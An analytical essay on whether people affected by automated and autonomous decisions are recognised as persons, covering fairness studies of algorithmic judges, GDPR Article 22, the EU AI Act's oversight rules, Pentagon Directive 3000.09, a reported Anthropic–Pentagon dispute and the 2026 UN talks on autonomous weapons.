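In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. The aversion persisted when the decisions turned out well. It weakened somewhat when the machine only advised a person, but was hard to remove.

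Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people about automated decisions on matters such as loans and insurance, in a laboratory study of 19 people and two online experiments with 325 and 65. One participant objected to "reducing a human being to a percentage". The researchers also compared several ways of explaining a decision. The type of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw more than one. No type was clearly best, though explanations that cited a similar earlier case tended to seem less fair.

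In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether better procedures could make up for having a machine as judge. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read about a man called John seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost, but the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether he could work out how much each factor had counted. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case.

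| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| John can understand how the decision was reached | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm about as fair as a human judge when the algorithm offered a hearing and an understandable decision and the judge offered neither. They still rated a human judge who offered both as fairer than the algorithm, because these improvements raised ratings of human judges about as much as ratings of algorithms.

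Chen and colleagues also examined why people preferred the human judge. In the bail case, they estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29.3 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27.3 per cent. The belief that a human would better understand John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and the feeling that he had been able to speak explained only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If they are roughly right, better machines could remove a reason many people object to machine judges. However, participants were judging a stranger's case, and they might care more about being understood if they were facing prison themselves. None of the cases involved a death sentence.

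More recent studies suggest that people mind some uses of machines much less than others. *Fair governance with humans and machines* compares mixtures of human and machine decision-making in policing, school admissions and refugee relocation. People rated fully automated decisions the least fair and machine predictions with a great deal of human involvement the most fair, above decisions by humans alone. In a survey about courts, Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel found that people thought it fairer to use algorithms for gathering information than for later stages such as choosing the outcome.

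### Is being heard part of recognition?

John lost every time, but giving him a hearing made the procedure seem fairer. The hearing might have given him something he was owed, or only the appearance of it. If a court recorded his speech, deleted the file without listening to it and didn't tell him, he could leave just as satisfied.

Chen and colleagues discuss two legal philosophers who give reasons to think that a real hearing is owed. Lon Fuller held that a court's judgment differs from other ways of settling a matter because the affected person can take part by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron wrote that legal procedure treats people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". This fits Darwall's view that respecting someone includes accepting that he can make claims on you. A judge who sentenced Woodson correctly but refused to let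 him speak would have weighed many facts about him and ignored the fact that he could answer for himself.

A hearing counts as recognition only if what the person says can change the decision. That depends partly on what he knows. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, point out that when people cannot understand the criteria behind a decision or how they are weighted, they are less able to detect, prove and contest a bad outcome. Loomis could have told the court that he had been arrested 11 times and not 12, but he could not argue about how much an arrest should count, because he did not know how much it did count. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base the right to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision.

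A right to contest a decision can make up for a failure to recognise someone as a person when it was made, as when a driver appeals against a parking fine. European rules on automated decisions rely partly on this idea. Appeals against an execution or the withdrawal of life support are useful only if someone hears them before the decision is carried out.

Doctors owe recognition even to a patient who is unconscious, so recognition must involve more than being heard. She can't contest an automated prediction about her. But if her daughter knows that the patient changed her mind about life support after watching her sister die, the daughter should be able to tell a doctor who has the time and authority to act on it.

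## What laws and treaties require of the human decision-maker

A hospital can choose to give its doctors that time and authority, or a law can require it to. Most laws on automated decisions call for a human somewhere in the process. That person's role is usually to catch errors or answer for the result, and hardly any of these laws mention recognising the person affected.

### What the law of war already requires

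Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must take constant care to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

The laws of war make commanders responsible for what their weapons do. Officers must check what they reasonably can about a target and stop an attack when they learn they were wrong. The law protects an enemy soldier once he drops his rifle and raises his hands, but until then nobody has to consider sparing him. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out these rules, although customary law binds them to many of the same duties.

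### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Warfare* gives January 2023 as the directive's latest update, and OpenAI still cited that version when it described its Pentagon contract in February 2026.

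The requirement for an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force does not mean that a human must approve each attack, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that such judgement is different from manual control of a weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to switch the weapon on.

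To comply, the Pentagon has to test a weapon realistically, train its operators and give them controls they can understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack are exempt only if they fire at objects. The gun at the fence selects people, so it would need the review. If it passed, an officer could switch it on at noon, and it could fire at the man who came at dusk without anyone having to look at him first.

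The directive therefore requires a good deal of error-checking before a weapon is used, and keeps a commander responsible for using it. It is a department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops.

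Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. Someone who thought killing by machine violates human dignity would not have made that offer, so Anthropic's objection was mainly about errors, and better technology could remove that objection.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The two sides were thus arguing more about who could require human involvement than about whether humans should be involved.

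President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court was deciding how much human judgement the use of a weapon requires.

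OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to the terms it published, its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this promise may exclude fewer weapons than it seems to.

### The Red Cross's proposed ban

In May 2021 the ICRC called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and for limits on all others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people, which would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person.

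Compliance with the ban would be fairly easy to define. An army could not use the gun at the fence to select and shoot people, however accurate it was. The guard could still shoot them herself. The ban would keep the decision with someone who can recognise them as persons, but it would not require her to do so.

The 2026 paper defends the ban mainly on practical grounds. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without a significant risk of illegal attacks, for instance on surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. But its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told the American broadcaster NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

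The ICRC would still allow autonomous attacks on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which usually have people inside. A missile that recognised the shape of a tank could kill its crew without anyone having considered them, much as an anti-tank mine does. The paper's reason for treating tanks differently is that they are unlikely to turn out to be civilian. This is a good reason if the aim is to avoid mistakes, but it does not explain why the crew's dignity needs less protection than that of a soldier on foot.

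### The elements agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states.

The group first had to describe the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded an understanding shortly before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Under this understanding, a weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it works out which ones to attack. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that soldiers have already identified, such as a particular formation. This distinction resembles the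 best answer to the parity objection, which was to require a recent human judgement about the target.

The most disputed paragraphs were about human control. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation. It said incoming missiles can arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Israel did not want to require a human determination for each use, because people can also exercise judgement when they design a system or plan its mission.

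Norway replied that a decision before activation is sometimes enough but not always, since the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act, and pointed out that a commander could act with great care and still be unable to affect what the weapon did. The officer at the fence may have studied the gun's test results for a week, but she cannot stop it from firing at the terrified boy if she is at dinner when he appears.

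The agreed text calls for "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. It allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Some states wanted to keep the older phrase, "human judgment and control", because it made clear that the control must be human too. Türkiye put on record that the new phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control.

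The group's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, shows what compliance might involve. States would limit a weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it could make by itself. They would also ensure that people could switch the weapon off in time, and take measures against automation bias. The ICRC noted that these measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or number of hours. Norway wanted to keep the limit on the number of attacks because somebody would then have to reauthorise the weapon. If the limit at the fence were one attack, the guard would have to decide again after each shot, but nobody would need to have looked at the first man before the weapon fired at him.

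The draft also asked for "due regard for ethical considerations". Israel complained that the paragraph mixed too many concepts, and the final version dropped the reference to ethics. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, which also lost its references to predictability, reliability and explainability. The remaining text mostly covers obeying the law of war and keeping people accountable, and an army could follow all of it without anyone thinking about the enemy soldier as a person.

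### The November conference

On 16 November 2026, the convention's members began meeting in Geneva to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Early on 21 November, after all-night talks, the conference agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028.

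The word was a compromise. The conference's president said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate".

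Many more states wanted a treaty than the outcome suggests. In October, 163 had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for cluster munitions, though the main military powers might then refuse to join.

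### Whether existing law is enough

States that oppose binding rules often say the law of war already covers every weapon. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. India asked others not to stigmatise new technology and to remember that states face different security threats.

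The United States has objected to a general standard of control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States said in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. It pointed out that states interpret such terms differently, and preferred to spell out how existing rules apply.

Supporters of a treaty worry about this variety of interpretations. Austria argued that many different national approaches could undermine the law, and Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon results in a war crime. Others fear that these weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told NPR that criminals and other private groups can easily buy or build some of them.

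Opponents of new rules have a reasonable case on errors, because an army that cannot tell a labourer from an attacker already breaks the law if it deploys a gun that shoots whoever approaches. New rules might still help by specifying how much testing is enough. The opponents' argument is weaker on recognising people as persons. Israel holds that existing law suffices and that it does not require a human determination for each use. If the second claim is right, existing law does not entitle an enemy soldier to a human decision, so it can be sufficient only if nobody owes him one.

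### American and Chinese statements

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. On its face, a country complies if a person orders the launch, even if that person is acting on a computer's warning of incoming missiles. Petrov's alarm shows why having a person give the order may not be enough to prevent a mistake. The United States had already gone further in a 2022 policy review, promising to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

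In both cases the aim is to prevent a catastrophic error and keep a leader responsible. A president who orders a launch cannot consider the people under the missiles one by one, but can weigh the fact that millions of persons would die.

The two governments have said less about other autonomous weapons. The United States announced during the November conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over such weapons that week, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Guardian. In a 2022 paper for the treaty talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed several features of these weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. The gun at the fence has an off switch, so the proposed ban probably would not cover it.

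### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Civilians affected by automated decisions have clearer rights in the European Union. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

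Under guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the woman might have had no effective protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

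This is stricter than the Wisconsin court's approach in Loomis, where the court relied heavily on the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. (Article 22 would not have covered Loomis's sentence, because the EU has a separate directive for criminal justice.) After SCHUFA, a bank that claims a human decided has to show that its staff weigh other evidence and sometimes depart from the score.

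Article 22 comes closer than any of the weapons rules to requiring recognition, because it treats the person as someone with her own view and a right to demand an answer. But she may be able to give her view only after the decision, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new version would list the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change. Britain has already replaced its own version of the article with rules that apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in a decision.

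### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include some that help judges apply the law or set the order in which doctors see emergency patients. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

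When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a better check than confirmation by one person, provided the second person has not been told what the first concluded.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about catching errors, but it also requires that the human overseer be able to reject the system's output. It sets no minimum time for a decision. A hospital could buy a well-designed system, train a nurse to override it, and then give her so many patients that she had only 20 seconds for each. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether her oversight was still "effective".

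The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so software that proposes bombing targets is exempt even if a European army uses it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that year that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

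### What a rule about recognition would need

A law could require the army to give a guard the conditions in which she might think of the man at the fence as a person, though no law can make her do so. It could also protect her if she then refused to fire.

| What the rule would specify | At the fence | What an opponent could say |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A minimum period for each decision, unless the man is already attacking | He may attack before it is over |
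| Information | A live picture of the man, as well as the system's label | Cameras fail, and enemies jam signals |
| Power to refuse | The gun cannot fire without her approval, and nobody may punish her for sparing a lawful target | The man she spares may kill someone later |
| Workload | A maximum number of decisions per shift | The army needs more guards or must attack fewer people |

The third row covers more than error-checking. Under most existing rules, a reviewer has grounds to refuse only if the system is wrong or the attack is illegal. A rule aimed at recognition would also have to let the guard spare an enemy she may lawfully shoot, as Orwell did. Zając would object that the guard has no authority to impose the risk of sparing him on her comrades.

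The faster an army wants to make targeting decisions, the more reviewers the workload limit requires. Antena 3 reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If each took one reviewer ten minutes, the military would need about 167 reviewers working at the same time. A large army could supply that many people, but finding enough with the right training would be harder, and a smaller army under attack might not manage it.

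Singapore's example of incoming missiles is a weaker objection to a rule about recognition, because a missile is not a person and the rule could exempt missile defences. But the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 believed they were firing at a missile, so an exemption would still need rules to prevent such errors.

Jamming is a more serious difficulty because it can cut the operator's link to the drone. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. Requiring a working veto until impact would forbid many of these drones. Requiring only that the operator look at the target before the AI takes over would permit them, but a soldier who dropped his rifle in the last few seconds could no longer appeal to the operator.

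An inspector could check most of these conditions from the guard's equipment and the gun's records. If the records showed that guards had approved 5,000 shots and refused none, he would have good reason to ask whether they were really free to refuse. He would still have to ask the guards what they were thinking about when they looked at the screen.
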